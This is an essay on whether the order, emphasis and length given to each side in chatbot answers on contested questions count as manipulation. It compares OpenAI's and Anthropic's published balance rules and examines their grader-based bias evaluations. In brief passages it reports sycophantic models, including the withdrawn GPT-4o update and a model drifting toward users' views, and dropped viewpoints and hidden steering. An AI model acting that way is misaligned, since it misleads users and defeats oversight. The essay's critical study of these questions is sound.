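If manipulation requires an intention to lead someone astray, an answer whose order is an accident of training isn't manipulative. Some philosophers require less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation cites Marcia Baron, who thinks it is enough to want a certain result and be reckless about how one gets it, and Michael Klenk, who thinks it is enough to disregard whether one's method shows people any reasons. The entry also describes an algorithm that tries out versions of a website and keeps whatever increases some target behaviour, such as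 voting for a particular candidate. Such an algorithm could end up using methods that people would call manipulation if a human had chosen them.

A chatbot could learn to end with the case against euthanasia because the people who rated its answers during training happened to prefer that order. Whether the developer intended this affects how much blame it deserves, but not how much the order shifts a reader's opinion.

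*Bypassing reason* can mean avoiding a person's deliberation altogether, as subliminal advertising supposedly does. The euthanasia answer doesn't do that, since readers can think about both cases. On a looser definition, any non-rational influence bypasses reason. By that standard, the euthanasia answer does bypass reason, because coming last is not a reason against euthanasia. But this definition also covers harmless behaviour, such as dressing up for a job interview. It even covers a surgeon who tells patients both the survival rate and the death rate of an operation, because one has to come first.

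Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum treat *concealment* as the main feature of manipulation, which they define as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. A reader can see the order of the euthanasia answer, but she can't tell that everyone else gets the same order without comparing many answers.

Telling readers that an answer always ends with the case against would remove the concealment but perhaps not the influence. Warnings about biased search rankings reduced the rankings' effect on voters but didn't eliminate it. Even open influence can be objectionable, because people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative although their targets usually notice them.

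The remaining test is whether an influence departs from what the evidence warrants. The philosopher Robert Noggle includes attention in his account of manipulation because people can err by focusing too much on something less relevant to their choice. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Without "deliberately", his description would also cover unintended influence. Putting mistaken diagnoses in the last paragraph doesn't make them more common or serious, so a shift in opinion caused only by their position is unwarranted, whichever way it goes.

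This test best explains what is wrong with the euthanasia answer, without ruling out all uneven treatment. If studies from countries with legal euthanasia showed that abuse was common, it would be reasonable to spend more words on abuse. But someone has to judge what the evidence warrants, which is feasible when the question is how often doctors misjudge how long a patient will live, and much harder when it is how much a dying person's wishes should count against the protection of others.

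It may not matter much whether the answer meets a strict definition of manipulation. Anne Barnhill, another philosopher cited in the entry, suggests that in practical ethics, identifying the feature that prompted the accusation and asking whether it is a problem is often more useful. Here, that feature is a consistent push that is unrelated to the merits of euthanasia and that a single reader can't detect.

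### Why readers changed their minds

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, argues that it would be a mistake to train a model to leave opinions unchanged, which a developer might try in order to avoid all these objections. He discusses the experiment by Potter and colleagues, in which conversations with chatbots made American voters more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden.

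Stray doesn't consider that shift evidence of bias by itself, because the reason for the shift matters. The change may be legitimate or even desirable if people heard better arguments, but not if the chatbots left out important information or perspectives. Training a model to prevent any shift would ignore this difference. It would give the model an incentive to argue against a user who was about to change her mind for a good reason, hide the relevant facts from her or lie to her.

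Stray compares this with a known problem in robotics. Engineers who want a robot to avoid side effects might penalise it for every change in its surroundings, but the robot would then also resist changes made by people or by nature.

An experiment can partly separate the effect of an answer's order from the effect of its content. Suppose that, compared with people who read about gardening, readers of the usual euthanasia answer become 5 points less favourable to legalisation, and readers of a version with the order reversed become 3 points less favourable. Both versions contain the same arguments, so the 2-point gap comes from their order. The average shift of 4 points presumably comes mostly from the content. By Stray's standard, that shift could be legitimate if the answer presented both cases fairly, but not if it left out the best argument for legalisation. Someone has to examine the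 arguments to tell which is true, because the numbers alone aren't enough. Stray proposes asking people on each side whether an answer represents their view fairly.

### What theories of moral language add

Stray's distinction assumes that people can tell good arguments from mere influence. Emotivism, a theory of moral language, makes the two harder to separate. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson argued in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937) that people use words such as "good" and "wrong" mainly to change one another's attitudes. On this view, when you tell a man that he shouldn't steal, you are trying to get him to disapprove of stealing.

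Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in what he later called attitude. Two doctors debating whether to legalise euthanasia disagree in belief if they expect different numbers of mistaken diagnoses. They may agree on the numbers and still disagree in attitude, because only one of them wants it legalised. Facts can settle a moral dispute only where people's attitudes depend on their beliefs.

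In *Ethics and Language* (1944), Stevenson defined a reason as any factual statement that a speaker thinks is likely to alter attitudes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*. By this definition, the fact that some patients die in pain despite good care can be a reason for legalising euthanasia, and a true story about relatives pressuring a dying woman can be a reason against it. Choosing which to stress is therefore part of moral persuasion, even in an answer that never uses the word "should".

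Wording matters in a similar way. Stevenson imagined a man who absent-mindedly calls a 59-year-old woman an "old maid" instead of an "elderly spinster". The two terms describe her equally well, but "old maid" will offend her even if he meant no harm, because of the feeling the term has acquired through use. "Mercy killing" and "assisted dying" also carry different feelings, whether or not the model that writes them has any purpose.

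If moral argument is all about changing attitudes, calling an influence unfair might seem to mean only that one dislikes it. The British philosopher R. M. Hare had a related concern and wanted to defend rational moral argument against the "propaganda" he thought Stevenson's theory encouraged, according to the New World Encyclopedia. Stevenson distinguished rational methods, which give reasons, from persuasive ones, such as emotional appeals, but he saw nothing wrong with persuasion in general. He thought a moving description of poor people's suffering might be the only way to create sympathy in someone who lacked it.

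Emotivists can still condemn some kinds of influence. Stevenson gave the example of a munitions maker telling people that war is good. He insisted that he was only describing how such influence works, and said he would be willing on another occasion to join in calling it bad. That would be a moral judgement like any other, expressing disapproval and inviting others to share it. Supporters and opponents of euthanasia can likewise both disapprove of opinions on the subject shifting because of which paragraph comes last.

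Emotivism is an early form of *expressivism*, the view that moral judgements express attitudes instead of describing moral facts. The philosopher Simon Blackburn developed a version called *quasi-realism*, which lets expressivists call moral claims true or mistaken. When a quasi-realist says that hidden steering would be unfair even if nobody minded it, she expresses a disapproval that also covers cases where nobody minds. She can therefore call the euthanasia answer unfair, give her reasons and admit that she might be wrong.

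Some critics doubt that expressivists are entitled to talk this way. Even if they are, quasi-realism doesn't determine which influences are unfair. People still have to argue about that, for instance by asking whether readers would object if they knew how the answer had affected them.

### Emphasis that tracks reasons

Moral realists believe there are facts about what counts for and against legalising euthanasia, and how much. They can offer a more direct standard, that emphasis is fair when it matches the real weight of the reasons. If protecting vulnerable people really did outweigh a patient's right to choose, an answer could fairly give it twice the space, and equal space could be false balance. This standard is close to Gorin's description of manipulation and to that of Massimo Renzo, who sees manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons.

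But both sides think the reasons favour them, so a developer who was confident but wrong could steer millions of people with a clear conscience. Fisher and colleagues argue that neutrality is valuable partly because it is hard to know which view is best. A realist who isn't sure about euthanasia could therefore support equal treatment as a precaution, without believing that the two cases are equally strong.

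Stray instead bases even-handedness on the equal dignity of the people who hold the views, whatever the merits of the views themselves, so his answers can differ from a realist's. A realist would normally see no reason to present arguments for a flat earth, because those arguments have no weight. Stray would usually leave them out too, to save readers' time, but he would include the best ones if the user believed in a flat earth, because ignoring that person's perspective would be disrespectful. He still expects the arguments for a round earth to be more convincing.

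### One system and many readers

Few people would worry about a newspaper columnist who always ended with the case against euthanasia, but a popular chatbot that did the same would reach far more people and push them all in the same direction.

To see why the second point matters, suppose that ending with the case against turns one reader in 200 against legalisation, and that the reverse order turns one in 200 in favour. If 10 million people read a chatbot's answer that ends with the case against, 50,000 of them turn against legalisation. Suppose instead that the 10 million people read 10,000 columnists, with 1,000 readers each, and that every columnist tosses a coin to choose the order. Most of the effects would cancel out. Typically, about 100 more columnists would use one order than the other, for a net shift of about 500 people.

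The effect size is invented, but the chatbot's net shift would be about 100 times larger at any effect size. The difference would be smaller in reality, because columnists don't toss coins and many share the same habits and politics.

An unwarranted push is more serious when it reaches more people, because it can then affect an election or a law even if no single reader notices it. Fair influence remains fair at any scale, and reassuring a million people with accurate evidence about vaccines is better than reassuring ten. Stray adds that a widely used system has to answer thousands or millions of controversial questions that nobody foresaw, so "the defaults must be right".

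This influence may be less objectionable if people have other sources, including newspapers, friends and rival chatbots. Fisher and colleagues call one version of this idea "neutrality through diversity". A range of systems with different leanings could give the public a balanced picture overall, as competing newspapers can. This works only if the systems differ and people know how each one leans. In 2025 Fisher and colleagues thought such a range did not yet exist, because most models leaned liberal. The later Washington Post test found more variety, although most chatbots still leaned left.

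If rival systems lean the same way, consulting a second one may only reinforce the first one's influence. The Oxford Internet Institute describes research in which several models edited social media posts on contested topics. The models tended to shift the posts in similar directions, for example towards gun control and against the death penalty, even when told to preserve the meaning. In simulations based on real social networks, these small shifts accumulated and gradually changed opinions. The research concerned editing, and simulations depend on their assumptions, so it doesn't show that balanced answers would have the same effect.

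Companies could also offer separate models for different political views. Hall thinks this would lower the stakes because no company would seem to dictate values to everyone. Stray doesn't think a choice of products is enough, because it could leave people in comfortable filter bubbles and because no designer can work out the right position on every issue in every country. He cites research in which models gave different answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to, depending on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani.

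The reply that readers have other sources is fairly convincing for euthanasia, because many people have heard arguments about it from their families, their religion or the news before they ask a chatbot. It is weaker for an obscure ballot measure, where the chatbot's answer may be the only account a voter reads.

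## What do balance rules in model specifications cover, and what do they miss?

A voter who learns about a ballot measure only from a chatbot depends on the developer's rules for balance. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish theirs. These rules cover the omission of views fairly well and the length and strength of each case more loosely, but they don't mention the order in which the cases appear.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now follows from five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance but kept objectivity as a default. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't guess that they want one. In *OpenAI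 Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The quotations below come from the 27 October 2025 version, so they indicate OpenAI's approach but may not match its current wording.

### What the two companies ask for

Three of OpenAI's rules apply to balanced answers. The *agenda ban* forbids a model from trying to steer users, directly or indirectly, "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". OpenAI's examples of steering include hiding relevant facts and "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". Under the *objectivity rule*, the model should describe significant views fairly, present the strongest arguments for each, and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". Under the *omission rule*, it should not deliberately withhold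 information that would materially change a user's understanding of the truth.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) rule out any attempt by Claude to create a false impression, including through true statements or "selective emphasis". They want Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. As a test, they suggest that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

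The two documents differ in style. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, while OpenAI relies more on rules with worked examples. Mowshowitz thinks the 2026 revision may have widened that difference.

### The rules applied to each choice

**Selection.** All three of OpenAI's rules apply when an answer leaves something out. In one of its sample violations, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square, and the reply describes the founding of the People's Republic in 1949, the monuments and the large gatherings but never mentions the massacre of 1989. OpenAI says the reply censors or evades the point of the question. A reader who didn't already know about the massacre would not notice the omission.

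The objectivity rule also applies when a model drops views because a user seems to dislike them, as models did in the study of Reddit discussions. But it protects only "significant" views, doesn't define that term, and doesn't make clear how many arguments each view should get. OpenAI marks its sample reply on taxing the wealthy as compliant, although the case against the tax contains no moral argument. An omission breaks Anthropic's ban on false impressions only if Claude was trying to create one, though a reply with an accidental omission could still fail to offer balanced perspectives.

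None of these rules covers which side should come first. A critic could argue that putting a view last is a kind of "emphasis", or that "attention" includes position because some readers stop early. But a developer could reasonably reply that both terms refer to how much an answer includes about each view.

Three of OpenAI's sample replies on objectivity, about dog adoption, taxes and affirmative action, set out two sides. The dog reply starts with the option the question named first, and the other two start with the case in favour. OpenAI doesn't comment on the order. A model that imitated these samples would learn to start with whatever the question proposes, and users would have no way of knowing that it always did this.

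Anthropic's test of whether Claude would be comfortable disclosing its influence might not catch this kind of steering. Suppose Claude always ended its answers on euthanasia with the case against. It might be comfortable disclosing the habit because it sounds harmless, or it might be unaware of the habit and so have nothing to disclose.

The objectivity rule covers length most directly, because giving a view more attention usually means giving it more words. OpenAI illustrates this with a question about whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. The reply it rejects starts with freedom and equality but dwells on the nation's injustices and recommends activism. OpenAI objects to the "heavy-handed emphasis", which most readers could notice on their own.

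Milder differences are harder to judge. A word count shows a breach only if the reader knows what share of the words each side should get, and OpenAI's samples don't provide that. The side that comes first gets 36 words against 45 on dogs, 54 against 64 on taxes and 19 against 22 on affirmative action, which is 44% to 46% of the words given to the two sides. OpenAI doesn't explain how these nearly equal shares reflect acceptance or evidence.

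The instruction to give the strongest arguments for each position would rule out the version of the taxes reply that replaced the argument about public revenue with one about public mood. Someone who supports the tax would probably notice that the better argument was missing, but a reader who had never heard it wouldn't. The instruction leaves open whether "strongest" means most convincing or soundest.

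Both companies also have rules about wording. OpenAI tells its models to avoid subjective terms on controversial topics unless they are quoting or citing a source, and Anthropic prefers neutral terms to politically loaded ones. Readers can easily spot a loaded term like "death tax", but they are less likely to notice when an answer says that one side's predictions "will" come true and the other side's "might".

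### An agenda of its own

A model breaks the agenda ban only if it intends to steer the user for an agenda of its own. A model that ends with the case against euthanasia only because of an accident of training may have no agenda, so the ban may not apply, even if the order influences many readers. Two other rules also depend on intention. OpenAI's omission rule covers only information that a model withholds "deliberately", and Anthropic's ban on false impressions covers only those that Claude tries to create.

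Another passage in the Model Spec supports a broader reading. OpenAI calls refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda", because refusing implicitly endorses the status quo. The passage doesn't mention the model's reason for refusing. By the same logic, a consistent lean towards one side could count as an agenda even if nobody intended it.

OpenAI has acknowledged this kind of ambiguity. When it had models rank answers by how well they followed the Spec, it warned that the Spec is "inherently underspecified" and that the ranking would depend partly on which model interpreted it. Its example was the rule that a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which people could interpret in many ways.

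The objectivity rule fills part of the gap because it concerns what an answer contains, whatever the model intended, so an accidental omission or lopsided length can break it. The rule doesn't cover order, so an accidental order probably can't break it, and readers have the least protection against being steered by order.

Because of the words "of its own", the rule also doesn't cover other people's agendas. In one of OpenAI's samples, a developer instructs the model to oppose affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model simply answers "No", and OpenAI comments that the user may not know about the developer's instruction. OpenAI generally allows such customisation but is stricter about ChatGPT. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it commits never to use system messages (its own background instructions to the model) to compromise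 ChatGPT's objectivity. This commitment rules out interference by the company but doesn't cover habits that the model picked up in training.

### Dividing 400 words

OpenAI tells its models to consider both acceptance and evidence but doesn't explain what to do when they conflict. Suppose someone asks whether a city should cap rents. Imagine that 70% of the public support a cap and 95% of economists oppose one. The model has 400 words to divide between the two sides:

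| Basis for the division | Case for the cap | Case against the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | 280 words | 120 words |
| Expert opinion | 20 words | 380 words |
| Equal shares | 200 words | 200 words |
| Average of public and expert shares | 150 words | 250 words |

A model could claim to follow the rule with anything from 20 to 280 words for the cap. If *w* is the weight it gives to public opinion, from 0 to 1, and the rest goes to expert opinion, then:

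words for the cap = 20 + 260*w*

So each extra tenth of the weight given to public opinion adds 26 words. OpenAI doesn't set a value for *w*, and a user can't see which value an answer implies. The conflict is smaller when the public and the experts agree. If 95% of the economists supported the cap, the case for it would get between 280 and 380 words.

Giving a view very little space also makes it hard to present its strongest arguments. This case for the cap takes 20 words: "Supporters say a cap would protect tenants from sudden rises and let families stay near their jobs, schools and friends." It has no room for evidence or a reply to the economists' main objection. A model that followed the expert split would struggle to meet the other half of the same rule.

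Expert opinion isn't a direct measure of evidence either. A poll in which 95% of economists oppose a rent cap doesn't show how confident they are, and some of their answers also rest on value judgments. Economists know more than most people about how a cap would affect the supply of housing, but they have no special authority on how to weigh a tenant's security against a newcomer's chance of finding a flat.

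One sensible response is to treat these questions separately. The model could write 200 words on the cap's effects, with 10 for the cap and 190 against to match the split among economists, and 200 words on values, divided equally. The case for the cap would then get 110 words and the case against it 290. But someone still has to decide to divide the answer equally between facts and values.

### When evidence can't set the shares

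Evidence can't determine how many words each side deserves on a question that depends largely on values, such as whether euthanasia should be legal. Under OpenAI's rule, the only remaining basis for dividing the answer is how widely each view is accepted.

When an answer gives each view space in proportion to its acceptance, the result depends on whose acceptance counts. If most people support legal euthanasia in one country and oppose it in another, a proportional answer would favour opposite sides in the two places. An answer based on world opinion might match neither country's balance of views. Proportional space also favours moral views that are already popular. A chatbot that followed public opinion in eighteenth-century Britain would have given very little space to the early campaigners against the slave trade.

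OpenAI makes an exception to its balance rules for fundamental violations of human rights, so its models should state clearly that slavery is wrong. This exception covers moral questions that nearly everyone now considers settled, but it can't show which of today's minority views people will later accept.

Giving each position equal space avoids the bias towards popular views, but the result depends on how the model counts positions. Suppose it divides 400 words equally among three positions on euthanasia: a complete ban, euthanasia only for the terminally ill, and a broader right to die. Each gets about 133 words, so the two positions that allow euthanasia get 267 between them. If the model combines those two into a single case for legalisation, they get 200.

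For moral questions, OpenAI also suggests presenting laws, social norms and different cultural perspectives without taking a stance. This gives readers useful facts, but it might make existing law seem like the natural starting point. Anthropic doesn't offer a formula for balance, which avoids reducing it to arithmetic but gives users even less to check an answer against.

### How Wikipedia and the BBC handle balance

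Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which addresses a similar problem, requires editors to represent all significant views published in reliable sources, in proportion to their prominence there. A view's popularity among the public or Wikipedia's editors doesn't count. This removes much of the conflict between acceptance and evidence. For the rent cap, editors would ignore the 70% in the opinion poll when deciding how much space to give the case for the cap. They would still have to argue about which sources are reliable and how much to rely on economics journals rather than newspapers or books on housing.

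The policy also lists ways an article can give a view too much weight, including depth of detail, amount of text, prominence of placement and juxtaposition of statements. An editor who thought one side gained an unfair advantage from where it was placed in an article could therefore cite the policy. OpenAI's objectivity rule relies on a similar principle of proportion but has no such list.

Wikipedia also has a way to settle disputes. An editor who thinks an article spends too long on one objection can shorten that passage. If someone restores the text, the editor can argue on the article's public talk page, add a notice that the article's neutrality is in dispute, or ask other editors to join in. The process depends on volunteers, who may share the same views or outlast their opponents. The analysis of how Wikipedia describes politicians suggests that the process doesn't always produce neutral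 text, but readers can at least see the dispute and look up who changed what.

The BBC requires *due impartiality*, which its editorial guidelines define as impartiality that is adequate and appropriate to the output, given the subject, the type of content and what the audience is likely to expect. This doesn't mean giving every view equal time, and the BBC can sometimes achieve it over a series of programmes instead of in a single one. The standard leaves a lot to editors' judgement, much as Anthropic leaves a lot to Claude's.

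Unlike Claude's answers, the BBC's broadcasts are subject to a public complaints process. In August 2017 Nigel Lawson, a former British finance minister, said on Radio 4's *Today* programme that average global temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous decade. This was false, and the presenter didn't challenge it. The BBC at first defended the interview but later upheld complaints about it. In April 2018 Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, found that the programme had broken its rules on accuracy. The correction was slow and concerned a false statement rather than a subtle imbalance, but an outside body could listen to the same broadcast as the people who complained and reach its own decision.

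A chatbot's answers are usually private, and two people who ask the same question may get different wording. A user can report an answer that seems unfair, but she can't show that thousands of other answers leaned the same way. By contrast, if the BBC always gave the last word to the same party, the other parties could prove it from recordings. Outsiders can test a chatbot with their own questions, but only the developer has the full record of what it told the public.

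### The case for general rules

A specification should not fix the number of words for each side. If it required equal shares, an answer about whether vaccines cause autism would give half its space to a claim that the evidence contradicts. Askell and colleagues point out that rules often fail to anticipate every situation. They also think training a model on a narrow rule can have much wider effects. A model that always has to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the user, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people. A model that had to give each side equal space might similarly learn to value looking fair over informing its readers.

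A general principle gives training an aim that applies to questions nobody foresaw. Askell and colleagues write that Claude's constitution plays a crucial role in its training and directly shapes its behaviour. OpenAI reports in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that its models followed the Spec significantly better than its best system from the previous May. It attributes most of the improvement to better training, though some may have come from changes to the rules.

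Published rules also let outsiders accuse a company of breaking its own standards, which is harder to dismiss than a complaint about taste. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* gives this openness as a reason for publishing the guidance. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. The Model Spec already told models not to be sycophantic, so critics could point to a specific rule the update had broken. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' published standards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that when OpenAI released its 2026 revision, it asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck.

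This argument is strongest where the rule is specific enough that a violation is easy to identify. If ChatGPT left the 1989 massacre out of a history of Tiananmen Square, a critic could cite OpenAI's sample violation. It would be harder to show a violation if ChatGPT put the case against euthanasia last in 10,000 consecutive answers, because the critic would have to argue about what "emphasis" means.

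Better examples could narrow that gap without making the rules rigid. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples OpenAI added in 2026 have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A sample answer on rent caps would be more useful if OpenAI explained why it gave the supporters' case 150 words instead of 20 or 280, and why it put that case first.

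## How do developers and outside auditors measure the slant that remains?

Checking whether a chatbot follows its developer's balance rules requires reviewing many answers. OpenAI and Anthropic use a *grader model*, a language model that scores another model's answers against a written rubric, for most of this work. Outside researchers have instead asked the public to judge answers or collected answers from people's own accounts. These methods measure slant but don't measure its effect on readers.

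### OpenAI's bias score

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) is based on about 500 questions that the company wrote on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, worded from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. The neutral question about the US border is about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded", and the charged liberal version includes a complaint about "racist border militarization".

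The grader, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five kinds of bias, which OpenAI calls axes:

- *User invalidation* means dismissing the user's political view, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- *User escalation* means echoing and amplifying the user's political stance.
- *Personal political expression* means presenting political opinions as the model's own.
- *Asymmetric coverage* means emphasising one legitimate view or omitting others when the user hasn't asked for one side.
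- *Political refusal* means declining a political question without a valid reason.

The grader then combines these into one score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. A balanced answer already avoids personal opinions and refusals, so asymmetric coverage is the axis that matters most for it. The definition of that axis includes selection and emphasis but not order.

OpenAI reported worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for its o3 model and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and said the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones, especially charged liberal questions. Asymmetric coverage was one of the three most common problems.

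OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate the objectivity described in its Model Spec, and even these did not score zero. Either the reference answers contain some bias or the grader detects bias where there is none. Either way, a score of 0.1 means little by itself and is more useful when compared with the reference answers' scores or another model's score. Comparison with the reference answers can't reveal every problem, because OpenAI used them to develop the rubric and check the grader. If they all started with the case for whatever the question proposed, as the Spec's sample replies on taxes and affirmative action do, the grader would be unlikely to mark that order as biased.

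The score also doesn't measure which side the omissions favour. Suppose one model leaves out a conservative argument in half of its answers and a liberal one in the other half, while a second model always leaves out the conservative one. If each omission is equally serious, both models get the same score, but only the second consistently favours one side.

OpenAI's evaluation excluded answers that rely on web search, because separate systems find and choose the sources. This makes it easier to test the model alone, but it can't detect the problem Hall and Miyazaki found in Japan, where models relied heavily on one party's newspaper.

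### What "less than 0.01%" means

OpenAI applied the same method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes responses on non-political subjects, such as recipes, computer code and holiday plans. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions.

A reader who wants to know how often political answers are biased needs a different figure. If non-political answers contain no political bias, then:

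rate among political answers = rate among all answers ÷ political share of all answers

OpenAI's post doesn't give the political share, but Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives figures for Claude, based on 250,000 conversations from a single week. The table uses the US figures to calculate what share of answers in each category would be biased if 0.01% of all answers were biased and all of those were in that category.

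| Type of conversation | Share of US Claude conversations | Highest possible rate of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 0.17% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 2% |
| Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 100% |

The last row doesn't plausibly describe ChatGPT, but it shows that a chatbot could give a biased reply to everyone who asked how to vote and still have an overall bias rate of about 0.01%.

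Claude conversations are only a rough substitute for ChatGPT responses, and the share about politics changes over time. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US conversations touched on politics on Election Day. If Claude's political answers were as biased that day as in the earlier week, its overall rate of bias would still have been about three-quarters higher, because more of its conversations were political.

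The estimate also depends on the cutoff for counting an answer as showing signs of bias, which OpenAI's post doesn't specify. Even the reference answers score above zero, so OpenAI must treat some scores above zero as showing no signs of bias. Judging answers one at a time can also miss a pattern across them, such as always putting the case against euthanasia last.

### Anthropic's Paired Prompts

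Anthropic compares a model's answers to pairs of requests from opposite political sides. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 such pairs across 150 topics. The tasks included persuasive essays, funny stories, evaluations of evidence and questions about what the model would support.

A pair counts as even-handed if the model helps with both requests and answers them with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that defended one position in three detailed paragraphs and the other in a few bullet points would get a low score. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also recorded refusals and whether each answer acknowledged opposing views.

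In November 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The Claude models ran with instructions to be balanced in their system prompt, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. Anthropic warns that system prompts can noticeably affect the results.

Newer Claude models score higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 in April. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described it as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5.

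Mythos 5.1 scored higher because it did better on requests for funny stories that argue for a political position and on requests to convince the user of something. People who make such requests aren't asking for a balanced answer, so the higher score isn't evidence that Claude's balanced answers improved.

Small differences in scores between system cards may also come from changes to the test. For the Claude Sonnet 5 card in June, Anthropic changed how the evaluation handles some output formats, which slightly altered the scores of earlier models.

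The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run website, reports that in October Anthropic announced even-handedness scores of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The site then ran 36 mirror-prompt pairs through two of the models. One outside grader passed Sonnet 5.5 on all 36 and Haiku 5.5 on 34. With so few pairs, the uncertainty ranges reached as low as 82%, and the requests differed from Anthropic's, so this test neither confirms nor contradicts the 99%.

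### Opposed requests and neutral questions

A model can do well on Paired Prompts and still steer people who ask neutral questions. Suppose one user asks for an essay in favour of a rent cap and another asks for one against it. The model writes each of them five paragraphs with good evidence, so the pair passes.

A third user asks whether the city should cap rents. The model's short answer gives the case for a cap, then the case against, and leaves out the argument that a cap could protect tenants from sudden rent increases. That argument may have been prominent in the first user's essay, so comparing the two essays wouldn't reveal that it's missing here. The comparison also wouldn't reveal a habit of ending with the case against, because each essay argues for only one side.

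Some of Anthropic's requests, such as those asking whether the model would support a policy, could produce balanced answers. But the grader mainly compares the two answers in a pair. If the model gave the same two-sided answer to both requests, ending with the same objection to rent caps, the answers would match perfectly and could look even-handed despite leaning the same way.

The measure of opposing perspectives comes closer to measuring this slant because it records whether an answer includes caveats or presents the other side. In the 2025 test, Opus 4.1 did this in 46% of its responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. But an answer could get credit for a brief, weak objection, which might leave some readers more resistant to the other side than if they had read no objection.

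Anthropic's test also covers only one reply to one short request, so it can't detect a chatbot that starts with a balanced answer and gradually moves towards the user's opinion, as GPT-4o did in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues.

### How reliable are the graders?

Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against two other models. On whether a pair of responses was even-handed, it agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. In a similar evaluation, human raters agreed with each other 85% of the time. Anthropic concluded that the models were substantially more consistent than people.

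Part of that agreement would occur by chance, because most pairs pass. Suppose two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random. Both would pass a pair 81% of the time and both would fail it 1% of the time, so they would agree on 82% of pairs without reading anything. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called *kappa*:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

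With these numbers, 92% agreement gives a kappa of (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.56, so the graders would have achieved just over half of the possible improvement on chance. The 90% is an assumption, and the true kappa depends on how many pairs each grader passed.

Graders can also agree and be wrong. For example, two models trained on much of the same text might miss the same slant. People may disagree more often because their politics differ, and a developer who wants answers both sides consider fair needs to know about those disagreements.

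An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes tests on a sample of 250 prompts, in which GPT-5 and Claude differed as graders on how much to penalise unequal arguments. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers that Claude failed. In some of these pairs, one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked. In others, both answers were helpful, but one had deeper arguments, better evidence or a clearer structure.

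A stricter rubric would catch more of these differences, but Anthropic points out that the more dimensions a test includes, the fewer models will pass. It gives the example of a rule requiring words like "although" to appear in exactly the same position in both answers. Few pairs of answers would meet this rule, because wording varies even between fair answers.

If a pair has a 95% chance of passing each check and the checks are independent, its chance of passing all of them is 86% for three checks, 60% for ten and 36% for twenty. This is a good argument against combining every feature into a single pass mark. It doesn't justify ignoring the order of the sides, because a developer could report order separately.

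In *AI's Political Architecture* (2025), Andrew Hall calls both companies' studies serious and thoughtful but argues that a company shouldn't use its own model to decide what counts as biased. A model may not detect leanings it acquired in training, and the public is unlikely to trust companies that grade themselves. The main graders in the two studies, GPT-5 thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also scored their own answers. Anthropic's check with GPT-5 reduces this problem, but both graders are still AI models, and Hall reports that model ratings of bias often differ from how Americans see the same text.

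### Slant as readers see it

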